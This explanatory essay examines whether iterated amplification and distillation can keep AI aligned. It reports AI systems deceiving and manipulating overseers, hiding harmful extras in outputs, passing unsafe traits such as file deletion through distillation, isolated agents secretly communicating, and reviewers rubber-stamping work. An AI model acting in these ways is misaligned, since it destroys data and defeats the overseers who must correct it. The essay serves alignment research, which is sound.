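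Christiano's diagnosis also fits part of the evidence. When some agents objected to a plan, the others ignored them and then stopped emailing them, so the final document drew mainly on contributors who had no objections. The team selected for compliance, although nobody had designed it to. Simple forms of review did not fix the problem, and reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work.

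These teams differ from amplification in important ways, because they had no human combining the answers and their tasks deliberately set profit against ethics. The study refutes only the plain claim that aligned parts make an aligned whole, which both Yudkowsky and Christiano had already rejected. It also gives some reason to think the failure is avoidable. When Shen and colleagues repeated the tests with the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the teams' ethical shortfall, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.483 to 0.045 on the business plans and from 0.154 to 0.007 on a task about treating hospital patients for sepsis. Two models from OpenAI showed no consistent gap, although one scored poorly both alone and in a team, and the other was bad at following the instructions for teamwork. On the news task, Opus 4.5 made single agents and teams more careful by the same amount, so the gap between them stayed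 at 0.142.

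## Whether an imperfect copy keeps the original's alignment

The other half of the induction concerns distillation. Even if H and the copies of A[n] form an aligned team, the plan fails if the imitation loses whatever made the team trustworthy. Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed that an exact imitation of a trustworthy person deserves the same trust, because it does what that person would do. Yudkowsky was willing to see someone like Christiano given "the keys to the universe", because he expected to get them back. He considered this way of carrying over trust the most interesting idea in capability amplification, since an AI trained to maximise a person's approval offers no such assurance. He and Christiano disagreed about how much of the assurance remains when the copy is inexact.

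### "X-and-only-X"

Suppose developers train an AI to write a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. They have a clear measure to train on, because they can run the program, confirm that it solves the cube and count its moves. The AI produces a program that scores well but also manipulates the computer's memory in a way that sends out hidden mobile-phone signals. Yudkowsky called this the "X-and-only-X" problem, where X in this case is solving the cube. The developers can test whether the program does at least X. They also want to know that nothing except X shaped the program, but they can't check this by applying a simple formula to the finished program.

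This gives careless developers an advantage. They can reward X and let reinforcement learning run, while a careful team has to solve new problems first. Yudkowsky did not think the problem was unsolvable, but he counted it among difficulties that together could easily add two years to developing a safe system.

A commenter replied that the problem came from rewarding a single task. If the reward reflected everything people care about, Y would get a negative score and the AI would avoid it. That works only if whatever computes the reward can detect the transmission, and the commenter conceded that an accurate model of human values is a huge thing to ask for. Christiano described the cause slightly differently, saying that reinforcement learning selects for X alone but is liable to produce an agent that pursues Y, and that the agent's actions then serve both X and Y.

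An exact imitation of H avoids all this because its programs have the same properties as H's, so it will not hide a transmitter if H would not. The post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* raises a doubt about copies that are very good but not exact. Human decisions come partly from planning, so a flexible model that imitates them well will presumably learn its own planning process. Planning is a search for ways to reach a goal, and the model's learned goal may differ from H's in situations that training did not cover.

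### Which differences matter

Yudkowsky argued that whether an imperfect copy stays aligned depends on how it differs from the original. A copy that behaved exactly like Christiano with five fewer IQ points would write slightly worse programs, but it would not hide transmitters in them. Yudkowsky thought the guarantee of alignment would still be pretty good in that case, provided we knew for sure that lower intelligence was the only difference.

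Suppose the copy's outputs are close to the original's in Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between outputs written as lists of numbers. Two programs of a thousand lines can be very close by this measure and differ only in the three lines that operate the transmitter. Yudkowsky expected the guarantee to disappear quickly if something clever chose where the differences fell.

A copy that only passes a Turing test, so that no person can tell it from the original, offers no guarantee against anything else in it that people cannot detect. That covers "an enormous amount of lethal territory", he wrote, and it is also why people cannot make an untrusted superintelligence safe by inspecting its outputs. Ordinary training can make the copy's outputs closer to the original's or harder to tell apart from them, but it does not guarantee that the copy is a duller version of the same person.

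One commenter thought this conflated two dangers, undetectable flaws in general and harmful plans disguised as good ones. If Christiano is not the sort of person who disguises harmful plans, a copy that does so differs from him greatly, and a high-fidelity copy should not. This argument is reasonable if fidelity means similarity of character. But training measures fidelity by outputs, and in the example of the three lines, a tiny difference in output reflects a large difference in intent.

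Christiano had himself found a separate problem with inexact imitation. In an essay from his blog, which also appears on Arbital as *Against mimicry*, a human shows a robot how to stack blocks. The human succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise knocks the pile over. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the human does. By several natural measures, the robot imitates the human best by knocking the pile over every time.

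If the robot fails deliberately with probability *q* and otherwise stacks slowly, it does the same thing as the human with probability 0.05*q*, which is highest when *q* = 1. The KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Taken from the robot's behaviour to the human's, it is infinite if the robot ever does something the human never does, such as stacking slowly, but only ln 20, or about 3, if the robot always fails. By both measures, the robot matches the human best by always failing, even though everyone wants it to stack slowly and successfully.

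A commenter pointed out that a different measure would fix this case by treating a slow success as close to a fast one, but conceded that there may be no good measure of this kind for written answers to questions. Christiano concluded that an AI that imitates its user might still do things the user would not do. Whether it does depends on how it approximates behavior it cannot copy exactly. Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* adds that imitation suits systems powerful enough to copy people, whereas practical systems are likely to be very strong in some respects and subhuman in others.

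### The AI that has to learn the imitation

Yudkowsky's most serious charge was that the scheme is circular. He argued that exact imitation is generally harder than outperforming the original. An AI that beats the nineteenth-century Go master Shusaku is easier to build than one whose games a scholar could not distinguish from Shusaku's. A person is far smarter than a pocket calculator but cannot imitate one without pencil and paper. The imitator needs all the abilities of its target as well as its own, so an AI that passed a strong Turing test would probably have to be smarter than any human. From there the argument goes as follows:

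1. Amplification needs copies that are intelligent and good, and that stay good when they work as parts of an enormous and very strange bureaucracy.
2. To learn such copies, an AI must be able to consider hypotheses as complex as entire human brains. This is a very powerful AI even if the people it imitates have an IQ of 90 and think for only one day.
3. An AI that powerful could slip harmful extras past its developers.
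4. Amplification cannot supply this AI, because the first round already requires it.
5. So the developers need some other way to trust a very powerful AI before they begin, and a method that good would make the scheme unnecessary.

Later rounds are harder because A[n+1] has to imitate a whole team. Developers may also have to wait for an AI this strong while others build dangerous systems that do not need to imitate anyone. They could settle for a rougher copy that a weaker AI can learn, but Yudkowsky worried that it would have to be so rough that the thing being copied was no longer very intelligent, no longer human, or no longer known to be aligned.

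In a 2017 exchange on Facebook, Christiano answered that nobody needs to control an extremely powerful AI all at once. He argued that before trying to build an aligned AI with an IQ of 200, people can build one with an IQ of 199 and use it as the overseer. The first round needs only a subhuman AI like those that already existed, and training by small adjustments should make intelligence rise continuously. Yudkowsky later replied that a person with an IQ of 100 could not build an aligned person with an IQ of 140 even in a thousand years. On his view, the first assistant able to help align anything would already be very smart and dangerous. Their underlying disagreement was about whether a weak assistant can do useful work on alignment.

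Language models gave the debate a real imitator to consider. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) makes a sharper version of the claim about difficulty. The internet probably contains a list in which each entry gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes. Anyone can write such a list by choosing primes and multiplying them, but predicting the primes that follow each product requires factoring it. Predicting human text perfectly is therefore much harder than being human, and nothing limits a model's abilities to the human level.

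Christiano agreed about the limit, but said in the comments that it is a poor guide to models far below it. He imagined a game of rock paper scissors in which each player sees an encrypted version of the other's move in advance. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, but winning a third of the time takes no special skill. He also distinguished between models that think hard to predict what a person would say and models that solve problems by predicting the steps a person would take. A model that reasons better by imitating a person's step-by-step thinking gets some of its ability from the imitation.

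OpenAI's GPT-4 could imitate a great deal of human writing, although Yudkowsky accepted that it still fell short of people in many ways. This weakens the second step of the circularity argument, at least for rough copies. It does not show that a model's imitation preserves anyone's character, which Yudkowsky's argument also required.

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter reject the broader fear that an advanced AI trained to imitate people would threaten human extinction. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), they answer six arguments for it, including one from Christiano and two from Yudkowsky. They consider being indistinguishable from humans a fundamentally safe target for a powerful learner. The robot with the blocks fits their view in one respect, because the version that is hardest to tell from the human is useless but harmless. However, their case is theoretical,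 and Yudkowsky's Turing-test example depends on who must be unable to tell the AI from the human.

### Yudkowsky's conditions

Yudkowsky also stated what would change his mind. He let D stand for the degree of imperfection that a scheme allows. A D-imitation is a copy of a person with that much imperfection, and a DD-imitation is an equally imperfect copy of an amplified team of D-imitations. He would take a practical interest in the scheme if he believed all of the following:

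- Developers can build AIs capable of learning D-imitations and DD-imitations before some other, unaligned AI ends the world.
- Both kinds of copy robustly keep the goodness of the people they imitate.
- Teams of copies are capable enough to perform a "pivotal act", meaning a single intervention that removes the danger from other AI projects, and the alignment of the members carries over to the team. DD-imitation must preserve this as well.
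- Developers can either trust one AI of this strength to imitate faithfully, or combine many untrustworthy ones into something reliable.

He saw an obstacle to each half of the last condition. Anyone able to trust a single AI that powerful could presumably use the same method to align a powerful AI directly. A combination of untrustworthy AIs would need a trusted judge, which somebody would have to produce, or another way of exposing bad predictions without impossibly large tables of probabilities. The combination should also run at most about 20 times slower than an ordinary system, which excluded an earlier idea of training a million predictors and comparing them. Christiano thought even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly be fatal. By 2018 he had also become pessimistic about large collections of predictors.

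### Informed oversight

Christiano agreed that perfect imitation would avoid the X-and-only-X problem, but he thought such imitation implausible and did not rely on it. He expected his imitations to make mistakes "all over the place" and wanted to ensure that "being a lot dumber doesn't break alignment". For this he needed a way to recognise harmful optimisation when it occurs and a way to keep it from appearing on rare inputs. He told Yudkowsky that if either proved impossible, "I'll be largely convinced that I'm doomed".

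Informed oversight was his answer to the first need. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes the problem using a strong overseer B, who wants to maximise some quantity U, and a weaker agent A. A produces an action *y* and receives a reward B(*y*). If B(*y*) is an efficient estimate of U(*y*) relative to A, meaning that A knows nothing that would help it predict B's errors, A does best by doing what B wants.

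It is not enough for B to be smarter, because A may know something about its action that the action does not reveal. Christiano's original example was plagiarised art. An AI knows whether it copied a picture, but an overseer who sees only the result would have to recognise every picture it might have copied. Similarly, the AI that wrote the Rubik's Cube program may know why the program uses memory so strangely.

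*Informed oversight* considers the obvious remedy of showing B how A reached its decision. If B can understand A's internal workings, B then has the same information as A. Christiano suggested that a system that generates explanations could share part of the agent's network. Another proposal was to reward A for the overseer's approval plus the amount of information in its explanation. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, points out that the two parts of this reward conflict whenever a good explanation would make the action look worse, which is when the overseer most needs one.

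### Preventing the worst case

An overseer may judge every action it sees correctly and still miss an input that makes the AI dangerous. In February 2018 Christiano separated two kinds of failure on such inputs. In a benign failure, the AI meets something unfamiliar and performs badly. In a malign failure, it continues to act competently, but in the service of an unintended goal. He thought it neither necessary nor possible to eliminate every benign failure, and he hoped to rule out malign ones with three techniques:

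- Adversarial training uses a second system to search for inputs that cause a catastrophe, then trains the AI to handle them. The search can always miss some. If finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds, the world will find failures that the developers cannot.
- Verification looks for a proof that no input causes bad behaviour. Proofs about large networks are extremely hard, and nobody can write down exactly what "bad" means. An amplified overseer might serve as a slow but trustworthy standard.
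- Transparency means looking inside the AI to see what it is thinking. Christiano considered malign failures easier to find this way than benign ones. Training makes an AI intelligent only in the parts that it exercises, so a competent harmful plan must use parts that were active in training.

He warned that repeatedly using transparency could remove the failures people understand and leave the ones they don't. He admitted that all three looked very difficult, but did not think researchers had found a convincing dealbreaker.

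Yudkowsky expected training to leave "weird squiggles", by which he meant inputs that look ordinary but make a system behave in ways its trainers never intended. Image classifiers already had this weakness, and no realistic amount of computing power would remove it. Christiano answered that he did not need to match a complicated boundary exactly. The AI could leave a very wide margin around anything irreversible and otherwise make ordinary errors, while developers kept training it on any such inputs it encountered. A commenter doubted that such a margin could rule out catastrophe, because a large task such as preventing a nuclear war consists of many small decisions. If they all go wrong in the same direction, the result is catastrophic even though no single decision is.

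Another objection applied the circularity argument to the remedy itself. An overseer that is good on average at finding dangerous inputs might still fail on the one AI that matters, its own successor. The reply was to include that case in training. About half of the overseer's training tasks would be attempts to find a malign input for the current AI, so an overseer that failed at them would not be good on average. Christiano still had to show that the overseer could do this task.

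The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano later founded, has continued the search for such techniques. Its researchers look for explanations of a model that never rely on trusting the observed behaviour of the model, or even of its components. They say this might help against a deceptive AI, which is a weaker claim than a worst-case guarantee.

### Traits that pass through imitation

Researchers have since found that a copy can acquire dispositions that nobody can see in its training examples, an effect they call subliminal learning. In experiments by Alex Cloud and colleagues, a teacher model that prefers a certain animal writes sequences of numbers, and a student model learns to imitate them. The student then tends to prefer the same animal, although the numbers do not mention it.

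van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment and extended it to other traits and models. Each teacher received an instruction to love something, and each student started from the same model as its teacher and trained on 10,000 filtered examples. In the most extreme case they reported, a version of the Qwen model named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 78% of answers, against 0.06% for a student whose teacher had no such instruction. When they trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's numbers from neutral ones, it did barely better than chance.

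This result supports Yudkowsky's warning about outputs that look right, because the examples passed every check and still carried the teacher's preference. But the transfer was inconsistent. Some students became less likely to name their teacher's favourite animal, and another model, Ministral, showed almost no effect. The study tested only preferences, so it does not establish how reliably a teacher would pass harmful motives to a student.

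Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, explain how such small signals add up. For a prompt *p* and a response *r*, they define a preference gap:

G(p, r) = log P(r | biased instruction, p) − average of log P(r | neutral instruction, p)

A positive gap means that the model assigns the response a higher probability under the biased instruction. For responses that a biased teacher writes, the average gap cannot be negative, and it is positive whenever the instruction changes the teacher's behaviour. A single example barely moves the student, but thousands of individually harmless examples can push a copy steadily in one direction. The correlation between an example's gap and its immediate effect was 0.05 to 0.27, while the correlation between average gap and total drift over 200 training steps was 0.77 to 0.85, based on ten runs in each setting.

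Liu and colleagues also limited the drift by measuring how far the student moved towards the trait during training and penalising movement outside a narrow range. This cut the rate of malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45% with little loss of performance on the main task. The method resembles a simple form of informed oversight, since it uses information from the model that someone reading the examples would not have. It works because the researchers already know which trait to look for.

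Transfer was also much weaker between different models than between copies of one model. This is awkward for amplification because A[n] and A[n+1] may well share a base model, so a hidden flaw in one could pass to the next. H shares no network with A[0], so H's good character cannot pass to A[0] in the same way.

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested actions instead of stated preferences. They trained a teacher model to delete files and accounts, had it carry out safe tasks, and discarded every record that mentioned deletion. Student models trained on the remaining records chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of ambiguous cases, compared with 1.2% for the untrained model. Individual training runs ranged from 8.8% to 59.8%. Part of the increase came from distillation itself, since students of a harmless teacher also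 changed. When the agents could investigate before acting, that general effect vanished but the tendency to delete remained, and 33.9% of the students' attempts irreversibly destroyed something, compared with 6.4% for the untrained model. The filter may have contributed to the transfer, because it removed between 155 and 336 of each biased teacher's 400 records but almost none of the harmless teachers', which left a pattern in the data that an auditor checking one record at a time could miss.

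## Whether errors build up over repeated rounds

Induction works in mathematics because every step is certain. The steps in Christiano's induction are claims about people and trained networks, so the most anyone could show is that each step very probably holds, and a long chain of very probable steps can be improbable as a whole.

### The arithmetic of repeated rounds

If each round has a probability p of turning an aligned system into an unaligned one, rounds fail independently, and nothing repairs a failure afterwards, then the probability that all n rounds succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1%, the risk of failure is about 18% over 20 rounds, which would ideally produce the equivalent of a million people, and about 63% over 100 rounds. To keep the total risk over 100 rounds below 1%, developers would need a failure rate of about 0.01% per round.

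In the thread under *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano hoped for a solution that would scale indefinitely for a given AI design. No fixed failure rate allows that. If pᵢ is the failure rate in round i, the total risk of failure stays below 100% only if p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … has a finite sum. A commenter gave an equivalent condition, that the sum of log(1 − pᵢ) must converge. The rate can keep falling and still not meet this condition. If it goes 1%, 1/2%, 1/3%, 1/4%, …, the sum grows without limit and failure is eventually certain. If it starts at 1% and halves each round, the sum never exceeds 2%, and neither does the total risk. So the failure rate has to fall quickly, even as the AI becomes more capable and its tasks less familiar.

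Taking smaller steps, so that each AI is barely stronger than its overseer, might lower p, but it requires more steps. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied this trade-off for a chain in which each trusted AI checks a stronger one, which then becomes the next overseer. They measured strength in Elo points, the chess rating system in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Every step must succeed, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances at each step.

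Suppose the final AI is 400 points more capable than the first overseer, the overseer still has an even chance of catching it directly, and overseers and the AIs they check benefit equally from extra capability. The formula from Engels and colleagues then gives a 50% chance of success in one step. With two steps, each succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. With three steps, the chance for each rises to 82%, but the chance that all succeed falls to 56%, and with ten steps it is only 31%. In four test games, Engels and colleagues estimated success over a 400-point gap at 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for the other three. These games are harsher than amplification because they set the overseer against an AI instructed to beat it, while in amplification the new AI should be learning from its overseer.

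*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues more abstractly that no general procedure can determine whether a self-modifying program will keep a given property after its next modification. Developers therefore need a new certificate at each stage, and a chain of certificates never guarantees that alignment will last. A supervisor capable enough to check the program would need checking too. But the theorem covers all possible programs, while developers need a guarantee only for the ones they build, and they may be able to choose designs for which a proof exists.

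The simple arithmetic can also be too pessimistic, because later rounds may repair earlier faults. A commenter under *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* explained that Christiano hoped corrigibility would correct itself as the rounds continued. If each round had a 1% chance of introducing a fault and a 50% chance of repairing an existing one, the chance of the system being faulty would level off at about 2%. Repair helps only if it comes before any irreversible harm and the faulty AI does not resist it.

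Estimating the total risk from the error rate of each round can also be too optimistic, because a failure need not belong to any particular round. Yudkowsky (2015) gave an example while discussing with Christiano on Arbital whether an AI's predictions of a person's instructions could replace the instructions themselves. Suppose the person would say something important in at least one of 100 rounds. In any single round they probably won't say it, so it is reasonable for the AI to leave it out, but leaving it out of all 100 rounds is catastrophic. Yudkowsky expected Christiano to answer that by the last round the person would be very likely to speak up, so the omission would be an obvious error. But there might be no last round, only a gradual decline over a million rounds.

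### Voting among copies

Errors can also accumulate within a round. If H's answer depends on ten copies of A[n], each with a 1% chance of a ruinous mistake, the answer has a 9.6% chance of being ruined. Christiano's remedy was reliability amplification, which lowers the rate of random failures by having several copies do the same work and compare results.

In the simplest voting scheme, three copies answer independently and the majority wins. If each is wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong when exactly two are wrong (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7%) or all three are (0.1³ = 0.1%), a total of 2.8%. Voting helps most when error rates are small, because it roughly squares them. Suppose each round combines ten copies and then holds a vote of three on the result. An initial error rate of 0.1% rises to 1% and then drops to 0.03%, and it falls even faster in the next round. An initial rate of 1% rises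 to 9.6%, falls only to 2.6%, and reaches about 14% a round later. Voting more than makes up for the errors that amplification adds only if the initial rate is below about one in 300, in which case the sum of the failure rates over all rounds stays finite.

In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano imagined that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. He thought a group of copies of himself could probably reduce this to one day in a billion, since a large group would be very unlikely to contain more than one copy with the urge at once.

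Voting is harder to arrange on open questions, because the good answers may all differ. Christiano considered a case with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each copy picks at random. If the copies that pick good answers cannot recognise other good answers, no vote can bring the error rate below 1%. He therefore wanted the copies to discuss their proposals before voting. A participant in the prize thread suggested that disagreement among the copies could also be a sign that something dangerous was happening.

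All of this depends on the copies making different mistakes. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, calculated what happens when they do not. In their simplest model, each voter's judgement is partly its own and partly common to all, with a correlation ρ between any two voters. For voters who are each right with probability p > ½, the error rate of an unlimited majority is Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is what voting does to a 10% error rate:

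| Voters | Correlation between voters | Error rate of the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 0 | 2.8% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0% |
| Unlimited | 0.6 | 4.9% |
| Any number | 1 | 10% |

If the correlation between voters is 0.6, even an infinitely large committee does worse than three independent voters. Li and Hai found a correlation close to this between openly available language models from different families, using votes on fact-checking, mathematics, code review and common misconceptions. Repeated samples from one model had a median correlation of 1.00, and a vote among three of them gained almost nothing.

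Amplification uses copies of one model, so the last result is the relevant one. Using different models would help less than one might hope. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but models that were wrong tended to choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that errors become more similar as models become more capable. If that trend continues, voting will become less useful in later rounds, when the plan depends on it most.

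These experiments measured mistakes of knowledge and judgement, whereas Christiano's example was a rare lapse of motive. Voting can still remove a lapse that occurs at random in one copy, but not a flaw that every copy acquired in training or one that a particular input triggers in all of them. Christiano treated flaws triggered by particular inputs separately, as the problem of security amplification.

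### Questions that no earlier round has met

Developers would also have to estimate p. To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 0.01%, they would need about 30,000 tests without a failure, and the tests would have to resemble the situations the AI will later face.

A commenter in the prize thread doubted that this was possible even in the first round. Alignment depends heavily on what an AI does in extreme situations, because having a very powerful AI is itself an extreme situation. A[1] is hard to test in such conditions. It might therefore match H perfectly in ordinary work but differ from H in the extreme situations that matter most, and later rounds would build on that difference.

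Christiano, who evidently wrote the reply, accepted that an AI would fall back on habits from its training when it met something unusual. He mainly wanted it to remain corrigible. This required corrigibility to be a coherent idea that an AI could learn easily enough, which he thought probable but far from certain. It also required developers to prevent catastrophic failures on unfamiliar inputs. He suspected that the techniques he had proposed for the worst case could do this, but he was even less confident.

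Another commenter thought the difficulty lay in the later rounds. He imagined each AI answering the questions it can and passing the rest down to its predecessor, until the hardest reach a human. Each AI would then have to recognise when a question is unlike its training data. An overcautious AI would leave the humans with too much work, while an overconfident one might learn the wrong values during training or do harm in use. One overconfident answer anywhere in the chain would be enough to cause such a failure, so he arrived at the condition on log(1 − pᵢ).

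Training the AI to recognise unfamiliar questions does not easily solve this, because the range of questions grows with its abilities. An early system might only have to organise a supply chain, while a far more capable successor has to judge plans that affect the whole world. Developers training the early system cannot sample the later questions because they do not yet know them. The successor might also exploit its weaker predecessor's blind spots to get a bad plan approved.

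The commenter saw no problem if the range of questions grew slowly enough, or if people could easily check every answer, as they can with a mathematical proof. But the second case still worried him, because it could produce an AI that was excellent at mathematics and programming and bad at everything else.

Christiano replied that this slightly misdescribed amplification, in which A[n] breaks a hard question into simpler pieces rather than handing it to a weaker but more reliable A[n−1]. After enough steps, every piece should resemble something from training. Another participant gave this as a reason to limit how much information each copy receives. Human training examples contain only modest amounts of information from fairly normal circumstances, so an AI that later reads huge inputs from unusual circumstances is more likely to go wrong.

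He also counted only irreversible errors, as in his answer to Yudkowsky about "weird squiggles", so an AI may guess wrongly about what people want as long as it treats the guess as provisional. He was optimistic that a smarter agent could recognise the dangerous errors and that a model could easily learn never to make them. But he accepted the commenter's basic point that the plan needs a guarantee about questions nobody can sample yet. He thought this might well be "the diciest part of the scheme" and called it pretty hard, though significantly easier than the full alignment problem.

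Together, the replies make a low failure rate more plausible but do not guarantee it. Most mistakes no longer count, and most small questions look familiar. But familiar pieces can still add up to an unfamiliar whole, as Armstrong's pigeon and the film reviews showed, and an AI has to understand a situation fairly well to know which actions are irreversible.

### Rade's argument about hidden errors

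Luca Rade, in a long comment on the prize thread, granted the plan nearly everything its supporters hoped for. He assumed that nobody could manipulate the human overseer, that informed oversight and the worst-case techniques worked, that voting did its job, and that the copies could not coordinate. He still expected IDA to fail to produce a corrigible AI, for these reasons:

1. H relies partly on memories that A[n+1] never sees. A[n+1] observes only what H and the copies do, so it explains some of their decisions wrongly.
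2. It therefore learns to behave corrigibly without learning the concept of corrigibility. Its behaviour is a close approximation with small errors.
3. Voting removes errors that an aligned agent can identify, but these are too small to notice.
4. The next round uses thousands of copies of A[n+1]. They all contain the same error, which takes a different form in each task, and A[n+2] learns from all of these forms.
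5. H is less capable than the system as a whole and cannot find the errors. If H could verify every output, amplification could add only a little capability.

Voting then keeps each AI close to its predecessor but not to the original ideal. Rade compared the result to a random walk with extremely small steps. If the steps are independent and equal in size, 100 of them typically end about ten steps from the start, but if they all point the same way, they end 100 steps away. In their experiments on hidden traits, Liu and colleagues found the more worrying pattern, a steady drift in one direction.

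Rade added that an approximation can become dangerous without changing, because an AI relies on rules of thumb about cause and effect that stop working when the world changes. An action that was safe during training may then be catastrophic, unless the AI understands corrigibility well enough to adapt. He also listed a shortage of human training data as a problem, and argued that all of these problems together caused the failure.

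The fourth step of his argument fits the evidence on shared errors well. The second step is weaker, because a system that learns from behaviour may also learn the concept behind it. According to Rade, Christiano regarded lost information as a general difficulty of learning, not a fault specific to IDA. Rade answered that people learn how others make decisions without access to their memories, but they do so by actively drawing the information out of them. H could give A[n+1] some of that information by writing down reasons as well as answers. A modern language model also learns many human concepts from text before anyone trains it to imitate H, so it depends less on H's examples than the learner Rade described.

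### Agents inside the system that manipulate it

In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, Armstrong considered that the copies might not stay independent. He compared H in a late round to a king with all-seeing ministers. H can no longer reach good decisions alone, so copies of A[n] have to summarise the facts and predict what each policy would do. They can lead H to any decision by choosing their words, and if they coordinate their lies, H cannot find out. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside evaluator's inquiry into an incident at OpenAI, roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate.

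Armstrong's argument requires only that the copies all share a bias and can influence H. They can mislead H without conspiring or saying anything false. If they all slightly favour quick solutions, every summary will make the quick plan look better, and H will see only agreement among advisers.

Looking for corrupted copies may make the problem worse. If H keeps the copies that look honest, a manipulative AI may pass more easily than an honest one, because it can adjust its behavior to look honest. Armstrong expected any imperfect test for alignment to have this problem. Over many rounds, the test would select for AIs that score well on it, regardless of what else they do.

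The manipulation could also start with a human. Armstrong imagined supervising an early round and worrying that the supervisors of later, more powerful rounds would make bad decisions. He might ask his copies of A[n] to find wording that would push those supervisors in the right direction, and might test it on himself first. Distillation would then train A[n+1] to manipulate its overseers, even though he had meant well.

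A commenter who had worked with Ought was more hopeful because amplification divides its work into many tasks that people can understand. Developers could inspect the network of tasks to find where a problem began, although distillation would make this messier. Armstrong thought that both of his examples would be easy to patch, and that someone might find a principled way to prevent such agents. But he called patching a method until nobody can find more holes "a disastrous way of doing things". He wanted a reason to expect that holes were very unlikely, including ones nobody had thought of.

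## Protecting the human judge from manipulative inputs

If a clever argument would persuade one copy of Christiano to sabotage a project, it would also persuade ten copies, so a vote among them would not help. Christiano called such an input an attack, meaning a series of messages that makes someone stop cooperating with the person they are talking to.

He assumed that everyone is vulnerable to some attack. In October 2016 he listed tricks, threats and bugs in the software people use to enter their judgements. He also mentioned "snow-crash-style weirdness", a reference to Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash*, in which an image destroys the minds of programmers who look at it. Complicated computer systems usually have many weaknesses, and he saw no reason to expect a person to have fewer.

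People's vulnerability to manipulative inputs rarely matters in ordinary life, because hardly anyone is searching for such inputs. A commenter under *Current thoughts on Paul Christano’s research agenda* described a physics textbook with subtle mistakes that would lead a reader to reason wrongly about certain questions. People can safely learn from it today because nobody around them can exploit the mistakes, but in a world with other superintelligent AIs, somebody might be able to. The AI in training is also a danger, even if it has no hostile intent. If it searches widely for whatever H will approve of, it is likely to find cases where H's approval is unreasonable. An AI that only imitates H avoids that search but inherits H's weaknesses.

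Christiano thought it might help to limit the search by keeping each new AI close to an attempted imitation of its overseer, but he still wanted a secure overseer. Comparing many possible actions and taking the best-rated one works well, so an AI that can't do this safely will lose to one that does it anyway. A critic replied that the overseer could run this search more safely than a training algorithm could, by deciding in each case how many options to test and which kinds to avoid. Security amplification is the main obstacle to adding search and planning to ALBA, according to a reply that Christiano evidently wrote in the thread about his agenda.

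### Making attacks harder to find

Security amplification uses copies of a policy A to build a policy A⁺ that is harder to attack. Christiano measured security by how hard it is to find a harmful input, because the proportion of harmful inputs can be misleading. Perhaps only one in 10⁴⁰ possible letters would ruin a particular person's judgement, but someone who knows that person well might write one in an afternoon.

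Each round is meant to multiply the difficulty of finding a successful attack. Suppose an attacker has to try 100 million messages to find one that works on H, and each round multiplies that number by a thousand. After three rounds, the attacker needs 10¹⁷ attempts. Distillation between rounds limits the computation required, as it does when amplifying capability.

The method has to work against attackers smarter than the human judge, so the judge cannot simply look for weaknesses and correct them. The method must also remove weaknesses that the judge never discovers. Christiano said it would remove only the weaknesses that came from the human. Developers would have to deal separately with any that training added, and they would still need informed oversight for each distillation step.

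A participant in the thread under *Prize for probable problems* described an attack that would be hard to notice in any single round. The attacker feeds A[0] inputs that improve its performance on its simple task but slightly distort its picture of the world. The distortion has no visible effect until the system is far more capable, perhaps around A[10], when it steers the system towards the attacker's goal. In the participant's example, someone plants ideas in a generation of personal assistants that lead their successors, many rounds later, to start a communist revolution.

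### The condition on simple questions

Christiano's argument that security can grow depends on comparing two levels of complexity. Let k_A be the complexity of the simplest attack that works on an individual. Let k₀ be the complexity at which splitting stops, because the remaining questions are too simple to divide. He needed k_A to be greater than k₀. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Any question at least as complex as k_A is also more complex than k₀, so the group can split it. It goes on splitting until every piece is simpler than k_A.
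2. No piece simpler than k_A can be an attack on an individual, since k_A is the complexity of the simplest one.
3. No member of the group therefore sees an attack, and anything that defeats the group must be more complex than k_A.
4. A group whose members are themselves groups raises the threshold again, until no attack is simple enough for anyone to find.

If k_A is 50 and k₀ is 30, the group can split a question of complexity 80 until every piece is below 50. If k_A is only 20, some pieces between 20 and 30 may be attacks, and the group cannot split them further.

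Christiano measured a question's complexity by how rarely it would come up, not by its length. He imagined asking himself to produce questions at random, using any method that was not actively malicious. If µ(Q) is the probability that question Q comes up, its complexity is k(Q) = −log µ(Q). With base-2 logarithms, a question that comes up once in a thousand tries has a complexity of about 10 bits, and making an attack a thousand times rarer adds about 10 more.

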